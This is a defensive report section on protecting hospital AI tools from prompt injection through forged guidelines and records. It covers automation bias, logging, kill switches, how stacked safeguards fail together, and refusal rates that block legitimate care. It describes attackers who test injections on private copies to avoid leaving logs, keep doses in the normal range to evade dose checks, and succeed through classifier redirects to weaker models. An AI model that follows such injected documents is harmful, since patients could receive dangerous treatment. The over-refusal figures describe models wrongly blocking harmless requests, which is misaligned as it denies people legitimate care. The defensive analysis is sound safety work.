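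Reviewers can become less careful when a model is usually right. Hauke and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, and link it to such models' plausible recommendations. They cite *First, do NOHARM*, which evaluated 31 models on 100 real consultation cases and found potential for severe harm in up to 22%. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may not look closely at the next one, even if an attacker has altered it. Hospitals can counter this by showing the patient's findings beside each recommendation and occasionally planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

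### Logs and shutdown

David C recommends recording a model's full input and output and every action it attempts. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed actions may reveal the attack before it succeeds. But an attacker who refines the injection on their own copy of the product can leave no failures in the hospital's log.

Logs are mainly useful after an injection has succeeded, when staff need to find everyone who received advice based on a particular forged document. They don't protect the first patient affected. To make that search possible, each entry should identify the documents the model read and the versions of the model and system prompt. The logs will also contain medical records, so they need the same protection as those records.

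Staff should be able to switch off one part of the tool. If someone finds a forged guideline, the hospital might disconnect the document store but keep using the tool for other work. An agent needs a faster and broader stop that cancels its pending orders and blocks new ones. Logging and shutdown don't have measured success rates as filters do, so hospitals should rehearse both.

### Why safeguards don't simply multiply

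Suppose a decision support tool receives 10 manipulated documents a month and follows 20% of them, producing 2 harmful recommendations. A dose check stops 90% of these, and a clinician stops half of what remains:

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 harmful recommendations a month

That is about one every ten months. But if the attacker learns to keep every dose within the normal range, the dose check stops none:

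10 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 harmful recommendation a month

The risk is ten times higher, although the model is no easier to manipulate and the clinician is just as careful. All the inputs are invented, so the calculation only shows how much the risk can depend on the attacker's choice.

Even the 0.1 figure assumes that the clinician catches half of the recommendations that get past the dose check. If a study had instead found that clinicians catch half of all wrong doses, those might be mostly the obvious ones, which the dose check would stop anyway. If the dose check stopped every error the clinician would catch, the clinician would add nothing and 0.2 recommendations a month would get through. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the errors that escape one safeguard are no harder than average for the other to catch.

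Safeguards often fail together because they rely on the same information, as the agents in MDAgents and the checking model in Clusmann and colleagues' scan tests did.

One safeguard can also weaken another. Anthropic's models pass some requests to an older model when a classifier detects possible cybersecurity risks. In the test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among those, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A similar classifier for biological risks redirected 5% of attempts in the browser test. Medical text could plausibly trigger that classifier, so a hospital should ask which model answers when a safeguard redirects a request, and test that model as well.

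### Choosing safeguards for each tool

Usually, no clinician reviews a patient chatbot's answers before the patient sees them. Limiting the chatbot's permissions does little to prevent bad advice, so safety depends more on the model's training, its filters and fixed responses for emergencies. A model that resists hidden commands well may still need these other safeguards. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic found remaining weaknesses in Claude Haiku 5.5's conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and that the company advises developers to add their own safeguards. If the chatbot also writes summaries for doctors, it should label the patient's claims as such, so that doctors don't mistake a false dose for a verified one.

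The best reviewer of an ambient scribe's draft is the clinician who was in the room, because they can compare it with their memory of the consultation, which later readers won't have. They should check the draft soon afterward, with the transcript available, looking particularly for missing symptoms and diagnoses. The scribe should not be able to alter the allergy or medication list until the clinician has separately confirmed the change.

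Hospitals need to protect the documents that decision support tools consult. They can restrict a tool to a guideline store that few people can edit, and require a second person to approve changes. Checking recommendations against the patient's findings, as Sakib and colleagues do, adds protection against forged opinions. The doctor should be able to see those findings and the original guideline, since a summary may repeat the attacker's version.

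An agent that can write orders needs the strictest limits. In the safest design, the agent drafts an order, separate software checks the drug, dose and patient, and a clinician then signs it. If the hospital lets some orders go through without a signature, it should limit them to a short list of low-risk actions that staff can reverse. While the agent is handling outside documents, every order should require a signature.

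Each safeguard will also block some legitimate care. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. The tests covered sensitive topics such as weapons and mental health, so the rate for ordinary medical questions could be quite different.

A chatbot that refuses a question about an overdose should still direct the patient to emergency help. If software blocks an agent's order for an urgent antibiotic, it should alert a pharmacist or doctor immediately, because a patient with sepsis could die while the order waits.
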